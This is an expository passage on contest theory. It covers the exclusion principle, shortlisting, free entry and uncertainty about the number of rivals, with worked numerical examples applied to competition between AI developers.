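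The pattern also appears outside Tullock's formula. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* examines a rule in which the odds of winning depend on the difference between efforts. As that contest becomes more decisive, at least two contestants sometimes spend as much as v2, and any others eventually drop out. When luck matters more, at most one contestant makes any effort, so adding luck does not always bring in more contestants.

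Some kinds of luck reverse the exclusion principle. In Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, each contestant's performance comes from either a good or a bad distribution, and effort raises the chance that it comes from the good one. For example, a company might search for a strong research team, which could still have a bad year. When two contestants share the same pair of distributions, each one's best effort doesn't depend on what the other does, so the favourite doesn't discourage its rival. If an organiser gains by reducing a field of three to two, it should bar the weakest contestant.

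### Three kinds of entrant

In an all-pay auction, a newcomer's effect depends on where it ranks among the contestants. The table compares the effects of a weak newcomer, a close challenger and a runaway leader in an all-pay auction with those in a lottery contest.

| Original values | Newcomer's value | Total effort, all-pay auction | Highest effort, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery contest |
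|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 40 | 30 | 28 → 28 | 22.7 → 22.7 | 28.6 → 29.3 |
| 100, 40 | 90 | 28 → 85.5 | 22.7 → 58.5 | 28.6 → 47.4 |
| 100, 90 | 300 | 85.5 → 66.7 | 58.5 → 55.6 | 47.4 → 81.8 |

A newcomer who values the prize at 30 spends nothing and has no effect on the other contestants. The same is true of any newcomer who values it below 40, even if a hundred of them enter together. In the lottery contest, the newcomer who values the prize at 30 does take part, but adds less than 1 to total spending.

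The close challenger has the largest effect. When a contestant who values the prize at 90 joins two who value it at 100 and 40, the favorite's average effort more than doubles, from 20 to 45. The newcomer spends 40.5 on average, and the contestant at 40 drops out. The number of active contestants stays at two, but total effort triples because those two now value the prize almost equally.

Adding a much stronger contestant to a close race can reduce total spending. Two contestants who value the prize at 100 and 90 spend an average of 85.5 between them. If a third who values it at 300 joins, the contestant at 100 cuts its average spending from 45 to 16.7, and the contestant at 90 stops competing. The newcomer spends 50 on average because it never needs to spend more than 100, so the total falls to 66.7.

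This is the exclusion principle in reverse, and it applies only if the newcomer is strong enough. A newcomer who matched the favorite's value of 100 would raise total effort from 85.5 to 100. A newcomer stronger than the favorite would still raise the total if they valued the prize at less than about 141, and would lower it if they valued the prize at more than that. The original contestants' values must also be fairly close. If they valued the prize at 100 and 40, even an overwhelmingly strong newcomer would raise the total from 28 to at least 50.

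Total spending falls further than total effort if the newcomer's strength comes from lower costs. Suppose that, instead of valuing the prize at 300, the newcomer values it at 100 but produces each unit of effort at a third of the usual cost. Total effort is still 66.7, but the newcomer spends only 16.7 on its 50 units, so total spending falls to about 33.

The effect of a well-funded fourth AI company would therefore depend mainly on whether it reached the top two. In the all-pay auction model, it would soon stop competing for first place if it remained third or fourth. If a newcomer kept spending heavily from third place, that would be evidence against the model. Luck might matter more than the model assumes, second place might be valuable, or companies might not know how they rank.

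### What contestants and organisers know

These results all assume that everyone knows how much each contestant values the prize. An organiser who doesn't know this can't identify the favourite and can only limit the field at random. In *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, Bertoletti (2006) considered contestants who know one another's values and an organiser who knows only how those values are distributed. Exclusion doesn't raise expected spending if the values are independent draws from the same distribution and that distribution has a monotonic hazard rate.

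Values drawn evenly between 0 and 100 meet this condition. On average, two random contestants spend a total of about 27.8, and three spend about 43.8. The third contestant is sometimes far ahead of the other two, but more often its presence means the leader faces a stronger challenger.

*Banning bidders from all-pay auctions* (Menicucci, 2006) studies contests in which the contestants know one another's values and the organiser is only slightly unsure of them. In some such cases, the organiser does best by choosing two contestants at random and barring the rest, even though all of them look identical beforehand.

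An invented example shows how this can happen. Each contestant has a 95% chance of valuing the prize at 100 and a 5% chance of valuing it at 200. Two contestants who value it at 100 already spend 100 between them, so a third who also values it at 100 adds nothing. But having a third contestant makes it more likely that exactly one values the prize at 200, and total effort then falls to 75 or less. Average total effort is 97.9 with two contestants and at most 97.3 with three. Barring the third raises effort slightly because the contestants are almost certain to value the prize equally.

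Gale and Stegeman note that if each contestant knows only its own value, and all values are drawn independently from the same distribution, an organiser who wants high total effort should admit as many contestants as possible. If some contestants are likely to be stronger, the organiser may benefit from putting them at a disadvantage, but not from barring them. *On the “Exclusion Principle” in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* also finds that exclusion does not raise total effort in a simple version of this contest, although it may raise the highest individual effort.

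The argument for excluding the strongest contestant is that only the top two compete and that a stronger favorite lowers total effort. Kirkegaard's 2010 paper explains that neither claim holds in general when values are private, meaning that contestants can't see how much their rivals value the prize. A weak contestant may then take part because its rivals might value the prize even less.

The second step fails because a slightly stronger favorite can make both contestants try harder. In Kirkegaard's model, each contestant's value can be anywhere from zero to a maximum, and the stronger contestant has the higher maximum. The weaker contestant doesn't know whether its rival's value is high or low, so it has less reason to give up. If the two contestants start out equal, a small increase in one contestant's maximum raises the average effort of both.

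If two contestants have private values spread evenly between 0 and 100, they spend about 33 in total. As the favorite's maximum value increases, total spending rises until that maximum is about 12 times the rival's, then falls toward 50. If both contestants were instead known to value the prize at 100, they would spend 100 in total, and this would fall toward 50 as the favorite became stronger.

Kirkegaard calls complete information a "knife-edge" because even a little uncertainty of the right kind can reverse the effect of a slightly stronger favorite. The original proof therefore no longer works when values are private, though excluding the favorite may still raise spending. The case for exclusion is strongest when everyone can see that one contestant is far ahead and the next two are nearly equal.

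## The view that an organiser should admit few contestants

Several economists have concluded that an organiser who buys research through a contest needs to admit only two firms. This conclusion about numbers is separate from the exclusion principle, which concerns whom to keep out.

### Paying for research with a prize

A buyer often can't write a useful contract for a new invention, because the buyer can't observe how hard a firm works and no court can verify how good the result is. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, analysed a research tournament as a solution. The buyer promises a fixed prize to whichever firm finds the innovation that the buyer values most. The buyer must pay the prize to someone, so it gains nothing by pretending that the entries are poor.

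In this kind of model, research is a series of draws. Each draw costs money and produces an innovation of random value, and a firm submits its best one. Taylor shows that each firm does less research when it has more rivals, so a buyer should limit how many firms can enter.

Suppose two firms have made ten draws each. An eleventh draw raises a firm's chance of having the best innovation from 50% to 52.4% (11/21). If ten firms have made ten draws each, one more draw raises a firm's chance only from 10% to 10.9%. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 2 per draw, the extra draw is worth making against one rival but not against nine.

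This dilution doesn't by itself make a small field better, because ten firms that each do less research may still do more in total than a few firms would, as happens in the lottery contest.

### Why two firms can be the cheapest choice

*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) uses the lottery contest as its model. The buyer wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost. It can adjust the prize to get that amount, and it can charge firms to enter the tournament.

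Suppose m identical firms each pay c per unit of effort, plus an entry cost F. Then

prize needed = Z·c·m/(m − 1)

highest fee a firm will pay = prize/m² − F

buyer's net cost = prize − m × fee = Z·c + m·F

The buyer ends up paying for the research itself plus every firm's entry cost, so each firm beyond the second only adds F to the bill. The field can't shrink to one, because a firm with no rival would win without doing any research. If the buyer wants 100 units of effort at a cost of 1 each, and F is 5, the figures are:

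| Firms | Prize | Fee per firm | Buyer's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 45 | 110 |
| 3 | 150 | 11.7 | 115 |
| 4 | 133.3 | 3.3 | 120 |
| 5 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

The argument for admitting only two firms depends on the buyer charging entry fees. Without these fees, the buyer would have to pay the full prize, which falls from 200 to 125 as the number of firms rises from two to five, so the buyer would prefer five.

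When firms differ in ability, admitting a third firm can cost the buyer much more. Suppose three firms have costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 per unit of effort, and ignore entry costs. The buyer pays about 129 for its 100 units if it admits the best two firms, and 153 if it admits all three. About 6 of the extra 24 is because the third firm does some of the research at a higher cost. The other 18 goes to the two stronger firms as profit, because the buyer charges every firm the same fee and can't set it higher than the weakest firm will pay. Fullerton and McAfee prove that admitting two firms is cheapest whenever the weakest admitted firm's cost, relative to the average, doesn't fall as more firms are admitted.

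With only two places, it matters a lot who gets them, and the buyer may not know which firms are most able. It could auction the places and charge the winners the highest losing bid. Each firm then bids what a place would be worth to it if it only just got in, in which case its rival would be at least as able. Profit depends on a firm's cost relative to its rival's, so a very able firm that imagines an even more able rival may bid no more than a mediocre firm. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, all firms bid the same, and the buyer can't tell from the bids which are most able.

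The auction also fails if firms differ only in the innovations they already have and cannot do further research. A firm that barely won a place would be certain to lose the contest, so it has no reason to pay for one. Fullerton and McAfee propose a different auction format and show that it selects the most able firms in both cases.

### Why two rivals produce the highest effort

Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also favour two contestants, although their buyer can't charge firms in advance. In a large class of contests, the buyer does best to invite two suppliers to innovate and then have each name the prize it wants if it wins. If one offers a design worth 80 to the buyer for a prize of 50, and the other offers a design worth 60 for a prize of 20, the buyer chooses the second because it gains 40 instead of 30. A supplier with a weaker design can therefore still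 compete by asking for a smaller prize.

Luck plays no part in Che and Gale's model, since a given investment always produces the same quality. The contest therefore works much like an all-pay auction, and the ordinary all-pay auction gives a simple way to see why two is best. Suppose m equal contestants compete for a prize worth 100. Each breaks even on average, so a contestant who spends x must beat all its rivals with probability x/100. For that to hold, each rival must spend less than x with probability (x/100)^(1/(m−1)). The chance that all m contestants spend less than x is then (x/100)^(m/(m−1)), which gives

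average highest effort = 100·m/(2m − 1)

Suppose identical contestants compete for a single prize worth 100, the highest effort wins, and everyone bears the cost of their own effort. In equilibrium, the highest effort averages 66.7 with two contestants, 60 with three and 52.6 with ten. Total effort averages 100 in every case, so adding a third contestant only divides the same average total among more people.

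Che and Gale find that if one supplier is more efficient than the other, the buyer should handicap the more efficient one. For instance, the buyer could limit the prize that the stronger supplier may ask for, which would give the weaker supplier more reason to invest. But Fu and Wu show that in contests using Tullock's formula, evening out the contestants' chances is not always the best policy.

### Choosing a shortlist from many applicants

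Many organisers choose from a large pool. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Y Combinator, a start-up incubator that interviews roughly the top 7% of its applicants. Such a shortlist differs from a random limit on entry because the organiser keeps the most able applicants.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on entry restriction models an organiser who chooses how many of n applicants to admit to a contest. Each applicant knows their own ability but not anyone else's, and more able applicants find effort easier. The organiser sees everyone's ability and admits the m most able. Those admitted learn only that they are on the shortlist. They then compete in an all-pay auction, in which the organiser divides a fixed budget into prizes for the highest efforts.

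Being shortlisted changes what a contestant believes about its rivals in two opposing ways. Each rival is probably stronger than a typical applicant, but there are fewer of them. Suppose there are five applicants, each equally likely to have any ability between 0 and 1, and one with an ability of 0.8 learns that it is one of two on the shortlist. It now expects its rival's ability to be about 0.77 instead of 0.5, but its chance of being the most able rises from 41% to 50% because three of its four potential rivals have been excluded. For a shortlisted applicant with an ability of 0.5, the chance rises from 6% to 20%.

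In the 2025 paper, the second effect is stronger, so a smaller field makes the remaining contestants try harder. An organiser who wants the highest single effort should admit two contestants and offer one prize. One who wants the most total effort should admit a fixed share of a large pool and split the budget equally among all but the last-placed contestant. The best share is about 15% if abilities are spread evenly from zero and 10% if they follow an exponential distribution, and it never exceeds 31.6%.

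The paper reports that, compared with an open contest with a single prize, the highest effort increases by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants, and total effort improves in proportion to the number of applicants.

These gains can't be right, because contestants who are free to do nothing won't spend more between them, on average, than the prizes are worth. Total effort therefore has a ceiling no matter how many people apply. The error appears even in a small contest with five applicants, two places, a single prize of 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the paper's formula, a contestant of the highest ability spends about 1.13, which is more than the prize is worth, and would do better to spend nothing. The proof shows that no contestant can gain by slightly changing their effort, but not that competing is better than giving up. The 31.6% limit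 and the advice to offer many prizes rest on the same formula, so they are unreliable too.

Sun and colleagues studied almost the same question and concluded the opposite, that every contestant works hardest when the organiser admits everyone. The results differ because Sun and colleagues leave one factor out of the formula for beliefs, the probability that all the rejected applicants are weaker than the weakest contestant on the shortlist. Liu and colleagues include this probability, which is low when that contestant's own ability is low. Leaving it out is enough to change the predicted effect of a shortlist from increasing effort to reducing it, so the result of Sun and colleagues isn't a sound argument for open entry either.

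In *When Everyone Can Submit*, a later paper by the same group, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier shortlist models often couldn't guarantee an equilibrium. They solve this by having the organiser publish a cut-off score equal to the ability of the best rejected applicant. All contestants then have the same beliefs about any given rival, whatever their own ability, and the contest always has exactly one equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy.

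The advice to admit two contestants and offer one prize still holds when the organiser wants the highest individual effort and has many applicants, but the gain is far smaller. The highest effort is 4/3 of what an open contest produces. In a very large pool, everyone on the shortlist is close to the maximum ability, so the contest resembles an all-pay auction between equals. With m contestants admitted, the highest effort approaches m/(2m − 1) of the most that the prize could induce, which is two thirds with two contestants and one half with a very large field.

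The gain is smaller still when few people apply. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 2026 formulas imply a gain of about 15% with five applicants and 28% with twenty. For some other distributions of ability, a longer shortlist is better when there are few applicants. In simulations where the organiser's assessment of ability was 40% noise, a shortlist of two still beat an open contest.

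Total effort, by contrast, is the same for every shortlist size, and one prize is again best. The remaining contestants' extra effort exactly replaces the effort lost from those who were rejected. For an organiser who wants high total effort, the only benefit of a shortlist is therefore having fewer entries to judge. That benefit may be growing, as Liu and colleagues report that competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, because AI tools make it easy to produce an entry.

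### When nobody knows which approach will work

The strongest argument for admitting more contestants is that the extra independent attempts can more than make up for the lost effort, as Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu argued in 2008.

If each of n contestants independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, this is 19% for two contestants and 65% for ten. The next column of the table accounts for dilution by reducing each contestant's chance in line with its effort in the lottery contest, which falls by 64% as the field grows from two to ten. The last column shows a different problem, in which each contestant picks an approach that has a 30% chance of being workable, and a workable approach always succeeds.

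| Contestants | Each has a 10% chance | Chance falls with effort | Each approach has a 30% chance of being workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 31% | 97% |

In this example, dilution removes most, but not all, of the benefit of a larger field. Ten contestants would do worse than two only if each one's chance of success fell below about 2.1%.

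Fullerton and McAfee's model also includes luck, but they can still recommend two firms because the best result in their model depends only on total effort. A hundred draws by two firms are as good as a hundred draws by ten, so the buyer may as well use the cheapest source. This assumption is reasonable if research means testing many similar chemical compounds, which one large laboratory can do as well as several small ones.

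Admitting few contestants is less reasonable if each firm commits to one approach, so that a flaw in the approach affects all the firm's attempts. In the last column of the table, two firms together have at most a 51% chance of success, however large the prize, because both approaches may be unworkable. Only more approaches can raise that limit. The 2026 shortlist model leaves out this benefit of adding contestants, since ability and effort fully determine each contestant's result.

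The number of different approaches is therefore what matters, and it may be much smaller than the number of contestants. Ten companies that train similar AI models on similar data may provide only two or three independent attempts. A buyer could also ask two firms to pursue several approaches each, if it can check that they do. A later section covers data from software contests, which show how the loss of effort compares with the benefit of extra attempts in practice.

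### What the advice means for someone who wants less racing

Someone who wants AI companies to race less can learn what to avoid from the organiser's best design. If the danger depends on the highest effort, two rivals competing for a single prize is the worst arrangement in the all-pay auction between equals. Cutting a field of three equal companies to two would raise the average highest effort from 60 to 66.7. Handicapping the leader can also raise the highest effort if it brings a discouraged rival back into the race.

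Prizes for runners-up, by contrast, reduce effort. In the 2026 model, any reward for last place makes every contestant try less hard, because they have less to lose. If the company with the second- or third-best AI model can still make a good profit, every company has less reason to rush.

Adding companies is a much less promising way to slow a race, because it never lowers total effort in an all-pay auction or a lottery contest between equals. Each newcomer may also bring another approach, which raises the chance that at least one approach works. A buyer welcomes that, but it gives someone who fears a sudden breakthrough a reason to want fewer companies.

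In Fullerton and McAfee's model, two firms do less research than five if the prize is fixed, so the buyer offers a larger prize to make up for it. In the AI race, no one sets the prize to obtain a chosen amount of research, so having fewer companies would not automatically mean a larger reward. The result therefore doesn't imply that two companies race harder than five.

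## The view that entry costs keep the field small

Many races are open to anyone who can pay the entry cost, F, with no organiser limiting the number of contestants. Contestants keep entering until one more would expect a loss. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, give the example of a research company that has to buy laboratory equipment or turn down other profitable work before it can compete. An AI company likewise needs researchers and a large supply of chips before it can train a competitive model.

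### How many contestants enter

In a lottery contest between n equals, each wins V/n on average and spends (n − 1)V/n², so before the entry cost each gains

V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n²

Entering is worthwhile as long as this is at least F. The number of contestants is therefore the largest whole number that does not exceed

n = √(V/F)

With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five contestants enter. Each spends 16 on effort, so total effort of 80 plus entry costs of 20 equals the prize. A sixth contestant would gain only 2.8 before paying the entry cost of 4.

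If the prize quadruples to 400, ten contestants enter and each spends 36. If nobody joined the original five, each would spend 64 and gain 16, four times the entry cost. That profit attracts newcomers, who lower everyone's chance of winning until individual effort has fallen from 64 to 36. Effort falls no further because entry stops once the gain is back to the entry cost of 4, and the prize is still large enough then for each contestant to spend more than before the prize rose.

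When V/n² equals F, individual effort is (n − 1)F, or one entry cost for each rival. Among races with the same entry cost, contestants in bigger fields therefore work harder, even though adding a rival to one of these races would make the existing contestants reduce their effort. The larger prize causes both the bigger field and the greater effort, so someone comparing these races might wrongly conclude that having more rivals makes contestants work harder.

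| Prize | Entry cost | Contestants | Each spends | Total effort | Total entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 36 | 360 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 64 | 320 | 80 |
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

In the third row, cheaper entry also doubles the field from five to ten, but each contestant now spends less. In the fourth row, the entry cost has risen as fast as the prize, so the field is no larger than before. If the value of leading in AI and the cost of reaching the frontier rise at the same rate, each company could spend far more while the number of companies stays the same.

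Much of the prize can go to waste even when the field is small. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, consider an observer who sees four contestants spend 75% of the prize on effort. If a fifth stayed out, the entry cost must be more than 4% of the prize, so, counting entry costs, the four have used up at least 91% of it. In the last row of the table, two contestants use up the whole prize, half of it on entry costs.

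### When contestants decide at random

These results assume that contestants decide one after another and know who has already entered. If ten identical contestants have to decide at the same time, they can't all follow a simple rule of entering or staying out. They would all lose money if all ten entered, and if nobody did, any one of them could have had the prize for the cost of entry.

Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, solved this by having each potential contestant enter with a probability that makes its expected gain zero. They studied a different contest, but the same reasoning works for the lottery. With ten potential contestants, a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, each enters about 53% of the time, so about 5.3 enter on average.

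The actual number of contestants varies a lot. Three or fewer enter about 13% of the time, and eight or more about 8% of the time. If contestants can see how many rivals they have, three spend a total of about 79, including entry costs, while eight spend about 120. Averaged across races, total spending is almost exactly what the prize is worth. When contestants together spend more than the prize is worth, it may just be because unusually many entered, so the overspending doesn't show that any of them miscalculated.

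Higgins and colleagues expect spending to fall short of the prize if the marginal contestant dislikes risk, and to fall further short when entry is expensive. But if enough potential contestants are indifferent to risk, they will be the ones who enter, and their total spending will equal the value of the prize, as before. Higgins and colleagues also object to the idea of an official who fixes the number of contestants for a monopoly right, because people would then spend money to influence that number.

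### When contestants differ in ability

When contestants are unequal, who enters can depend on who decides first. Suppose two contestants value the prize at 100, a third values it at 90, and entry costs 15. If the two stronger contestants decide first, both enter, and the weaker one stays out because it would gain only 7.3 before the entry cost. If the weaker one decides before the second stronger contestant, it enters and gains 20.2 before the entry cost. The remaining strong contestant then stays out because it would gain only 12.8 before the cost.

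Cornes and Hartley prove that the order of entry doesn't matter if the entry cost is low enough and there are plenty of contestants of the ablest type. In the example, an entry cost of 4 is low enough. Strong contestants keep entering until a weak contestant couldn't recover the entry cost, and weak contestants who foresee this never enter.

The most able type may have only one member, however. Suppose one contestant values the prize at 200, many others value it at 100, and entry costs 4. The favorite and two of the others enter. The favorite spends 48 and the other two spend 16 each, so total effort is 80, the same as when five contestants who value the prize at 100 compete. Total effort stays the same because ordinary contestants keep entering until it reaches the level at which they break even, and that level doesn't depend on who exerts the rest of the effort. The favorite takes the place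 of three ordinary contestants and makes a profit of 68.

The effect of a well-funded newcomer depends on whether the companies already in the race have paid their entry costs, such as the cost of building a laboratory. If the weakest companies haven't yet paid, a strong newcomer may replace some of them and leave total effort unchanged. If all five have paid, none has a reason to leave, and total effort rises from 80 to about 91.

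### When effort is very decisive

High decisiveness makes contestants compete harder after they enter, which leaves less profit to attract them in the first place. For Tullock's formula, each contestant's gain before the entry cost is V(n − r(n − 1))/n². If contestants again decide in turn, with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, the results are:

| Decisiveness (r) | Contestants | Each spends | Total effort | Total entry costs |
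|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 3.6 | 46 | 52 |
| 1 (lottery contest) | 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 37.5 | 75 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At r = 0.5, luck matters so much that thirteen contestants enter, and they spend more on entering than on competing. At r = 2, a second contestant would gain nothing by competing, so it would lose its entry cost. The first therefore wins without effort. Two equal contestants would have spent 100 if both had been forced to take part.

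Random entry weakens this result, because a contestant may enter in the hope of being alone. In an all-pay auction between equals, that is the only reason to enter, since competition uses up the whole prize whenever at least two take part. With ten potential contestants, the chance that the other nine all stay out must be 4% for entry to break even, so each enters about 30% of the time. Three enter on average, compared with 5.3 in the lottery contest. Total effort is still higher, at about 85 against 79, because the contestants spend less on entry.

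Fu and colleagues show that, under this kind of random entry, total effort can't exceed the average prize paid minus the average entry costs. Their formula gives a maximum of about 85 for ten potential contestants and 92 for two. If each unit of effort costs the same, an organiser who wants high total effort should therefore invite only two. *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry* (2008) also arrives at two contestants for an organiser who can charge for entry or subsidise it.

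The answer changes if each additional unit of effort costs a contestant more than the last, because spreading the work over more contestants then lowers its total cost. Suppose that doubling effort multiplies its cost by about 2.8, and five potential contestants again face a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4. By Fu and colleagues' formula, the best value of r is 1.5, compared with 1.875 if entry were free. As r rises above 1.5, contestants sometimes stay out and total effort falls, so giving luck a slightly larger role can increase total effort.

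High decisiveness can also keep out more able contestants. Kaplan and Sela (2010) found in *Effective contests* that contestants with low ability may be more likely to enter and win than those with high ability. In the related working paper *Effective Political Contests*, this happens when contestants' entry costs are private.

A simpler example, in which everyone knows the entry cost, shows one way a stronger contestant can stay out while a weaker one enters. Two contestants value the prize at 100 and 90 in an all-pay auction that costs 15 to enter. If the stronger one expects the weaker one to enter, it expects to gain only the difference of 10, which is less than the entry cost, so it stays out and the weaker one wins unopposed. Kaplan and Sela propose a fee that only the winner pays. With a fee of 80, winning is worth 20 to the stronger contestant and 10 to the weaker one, so only the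 stronger can recover the entry cost.

### Why free entry can bring in too many

A newcomer compares its entry cost with its own gain, but part of that gain comes from other contestants. The fifth contestant to enter a race for a prize of 100 gains 4 and pays an entry cost of 4. The other four contestants' gains fall from 6.25 to 4 each, a total loss of 9 that the newcomer has no reason to take into account.

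Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, found the same problem in ordinary markets and called it the business-stealing effect. They compared the number of firms that enter with the number a planner would choose if it couldn't control how firms behave after entry. If all firms sell the same product above the cost of making another unit, and each sells less when a rival enters, free entry tends to bring in too many firms.

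In their example with a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter when three would be best, and thirteen enter when five would be best. The harm is less than one might expect from so many extra firms, at 7.8% of the market's potential value in the first case and 5.2% in the second. Entry can also fall short of the best number because firms come in whole numbers, but by no more than one firm.

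Their closest parallel to a contest is a market in which the firms that enter form a cartel. Total output is then the same however many firms enter, so each firm after the first adds only another set-up cost. Entry continues until these costs have used up the monopoly profit.

But newcomers may bring benefits that they can't charge for. Mankiw and Whinston show that too few firms may enter if buyers value variety, and Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, find that too few enter if newcomers increase other firms' business. An AI company that mainly takes customers from its rivals resembles the business-stealing case. One that publishes methods its rivals can use may be worth more to society than it earns. These models leave out any danger that a new developer creates for outsiders.

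### A forecast of half a dozen contenders

Naudé and Dimitri used a contest model to argue that few teams would ever compete to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can solve problems as broadly as a human can. Their model has no separate entry cost. Instead, research is difficult enough that a team may fail even without a rival. If two teams do x_i and x_j units of research, team i's chance of winning is

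p_i = a_i·x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j)

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is for that team. Each unit of research costs c, and the prize is worth 1. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. It therefore keeps adding research until its expected winnings only just cover its costs, which happens when

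x_i = a_i/c_i − b_i − x_j

They call a/c − b the competition coefficient. It is the largest total amount of research by both teams at which this team can still break even.

Suppose both teams have b = 2 and c = 0.1, but the leader has a = 0.8 and the second team has a = 0.6. Their coefficients are 6 and 4. The leader does 6 units of research, which cost 0.6 and give it a 60% chance of winning. The second team could break even only if total research were 4 or less, so it stays out. With any number of teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient take part.

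Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of competing teams was unlikely ever to be very large, with "no more than half a dozen or so" serious contenders. As support, they noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated US patent applications in machine learning, and added that Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba were also increasing their research.

The model predicts a single contender if the teams' coefficients differ even slightly, while with exactly equal coefficients a hundred teams could share the research in any proportions. The estimate of half a dozen came from looking at the industry in 2018, not from the model, so a present-day count near six would not confirm the model. Patents were also a weak guide to who the contenders would be, since Anthropic, for example, didn't exist until 2021.

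The prediction of a single contender also depends on what the leader wants. Naudé and Dimitri's own second proposition covers a leader that maximises profit. In the example, such a leader would do only 2 units of research if it were alone, and this leaves room for the second team. In equilibrium the leader does 1.5 units and the second team does 2.5, which gives them chances of 20% and 25%. The weaker team is now more likely to win, because it still spends everything it expects to gain while the leader holds back. (The end of the paper's literature review states this result the wrong way round, with more competitors when the leader maximises its chance of winning.)

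If both teams maximise profit, both still compete, doing about 1.9 and 0.9 units of research. The weaker team would stay out only if its coefficient were at most 2, a third of the leader's. The claim that only the best team competes therefore fits a leader willing to spend its entire expected prize on winning. Some AI companies may care that much about being first, but a company whose investors expect a return has reason to spend less.

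The same assumption affects the policy advice. Naudé and Dimitri suggest taxing the winner more heavily the more dangerous its AI is. In the example, a 50% tax would cut the leader's coefficient from 6 to 2, and a 75% tax would end its research. They also find that a second prize, for advanced AI that falls short of the main goal, makes teams do more research. Rewards for runners-up had the opposite effect in the shortlist model of the previous section, where the organiser divided a fixed budget. Here the second prize is additional money, and a team's chance of winning it grows with its research.

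For equal companies in a lottery contest, the free-entry formula gives a field of exactly six if the entry cost is between about 2.0% and 2.8% of the prize. For a prize worth $1 trillion, that is roughly $20 billion to $28 billion.

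## Does it matter whether contestants know how many rivals they have?

The results so far mostly assume that contestants know how many rivals they have before deciding how hard to try. An AI company often doesn't know this, because a competitor may be training a model in secret or a government may be funding an unannounced project. In a lottery contest, contestants usually put in less effort when the number of rivals is uncertain than when they know it equals the average. But announcing the true number doesn't raise effort on average.

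### Effort against an unknown number of rivals

Suppose k rivals take part in a lottery contest, and each contestant knows only how likely each value of k is. If one contestant spends x and every active rival spends y, the contestant's average gain is

V·E[x/(x + k·y)] − x

where E means the average over the possible values of k. As before, the last unit of effort must raise expected winnings by exactly 1, so V·E[k·y/(x + k·y)²] = 1. Setting x = y gives

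individual effort = V·E[k/(k + 1)²]

Each contestant therefore spends the average of what it would have spent against each possible number of rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and there are four possible rivals, each of whom takes part with probability one half:

| Active rivals (k) | Probability | Effort if k were known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 25 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 18.8 |
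| 4 | 1/16 | 16 |

Average effort is about 20.3, compared with 22.2 if exactly two rivals were certain to take part. Most of the difference comes from the 1/16 chance of having no rivals, in which case a contestant wins however little it spends. The rest arises because the chance of facing three or four rivals lowers average effort more than the chance of facing only one raises it.

Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, proved in general that uncertainty about the number of contestants lowers total effort, compared with a contest whose number is fixed at the same average, as long as at least one contestant is sure to take part. In the lottery contest, each added contestant raises the total by less than the one before. With a prize of 100, contestants therefore spend 62.5 in total on average if there are equally likely to be two or four of them, but 66.7 if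 there are always three. Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that this may help explain why measured spending on rent-seeking is much lower than other theories predict.

Uncertainty can also change the effect of adding a potential rival. When everyone is sure to take part, individual effort falls as the number of equal contestants grows. *Contests with an unknown number of contestants* (Münster, 2006) found that effort can rise instead if only a small fraction of potential contestants is likely to take part, because additional potential rivals mainly reduce the chance that a contestant is alone. If each potential rival takes part with a probability of 10%, a contestant with one potential rival spends 2.5, one with four spends 8.4 and one with nine spends 14.5.

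The probability of taking part matters in a similar way. Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, showed that with more than two potential contestants, individual effort first rises and then falls as this probability increases, while total effort always rises. With five potential contestants and a prize of 100, the formula gives:

| Probability that each takes part | Chance that an active contestant is alone | Each active contestant spends | Average total effort |
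|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 32% | 16.2 | 20.2 |
| 50% | 6% | 20.3 | 50.7 |
| 75% | 0.4% | 18.8 | 70.6 |
| 100% | 0% | 16.0 | 80.0 |

In the third row, all five contestants occasionally turn up, and they then spend slightly more than 101 in total for a prize worth 100. Total spending can't exceed the value of the prize in a lottery contest between equal contestants who know how many rivals they have.

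### Whether announcing the number changes effort

Suppose an organiser promises beforehand to announce how many contestants are taking part. Each contestant then spends V·k/(k + 1)² when it has k rivals. In the example with four possible rivals, it spends 25 with probability 1/4, 22.2 with probability 3/8, and so on. The announcement makes a contestant's effort depend on the actual number of rivals, but its average effort is V·E[k/(k + 1)²], or 20.3, the same as when it doesn't know the number.

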